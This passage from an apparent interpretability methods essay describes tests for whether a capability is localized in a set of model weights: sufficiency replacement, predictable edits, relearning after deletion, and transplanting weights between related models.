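A *sufficiency* test, like Gao and colleagues' test of their small circuits, replaces everything outside the set and checks whether the behaviour survives. If a coding region contains 0.3% of a model's weights, zeroing the rest would also destroy the model's ability to use language. A fairer test would replace the other weights with those of an earlier version of the model that can write prose but can't program.

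In a test of *predictable edits*, the researcher states in advance how a new value will change the output. For example, someone who claims to have found where a model stores a syntax rule could predict exactly which programs the model will write differently after an edit. The researcher should also train the best possible edits of the same size elsewhere, as Wang and Veitch did. If those work equally well, the edit is not evidence for any particular location.

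In a *relearning* test, researchers delete the set of weights and measure how much training it takes to restore the behaviour. They compare this with recovery from an equally damaging deletion elsewhere in the model. Slow recovery would suggest that the deleted weights stored the capability, but wouldn't prove it, because a deletion can also remove something the model needs for learning. Researchers can check for this by testing how quickly the damaged model learns new material of the same kind. If it learns the new material as fast as an intact model does but relearns the old material slowly, the deletion probably removed content.

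A *transplant* copies the set of weights into another model that lacks the capability. It is certain to succeed with Chang and colleagues' planted sentences, because all the other weights are identical and the copy recreates the model containing the planted sentence. It would be a real test with Boglioni and colleagues' models, because training on ordinary text also changed the surrounding weights. Independently trained models usually differ by a rotation of the residual stream, so the donor and recipient should be versions of the same model, or the researcher has to align their coordinates first.

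The recipient must also lack the capability, not just be unreliable at it. For example, Lu and colleagues' pattern of deletions mostly made Llama-3-8B more reliable, and it would be very unlikely to give the ability to do arithmetic to a version of the model that had never learned it.
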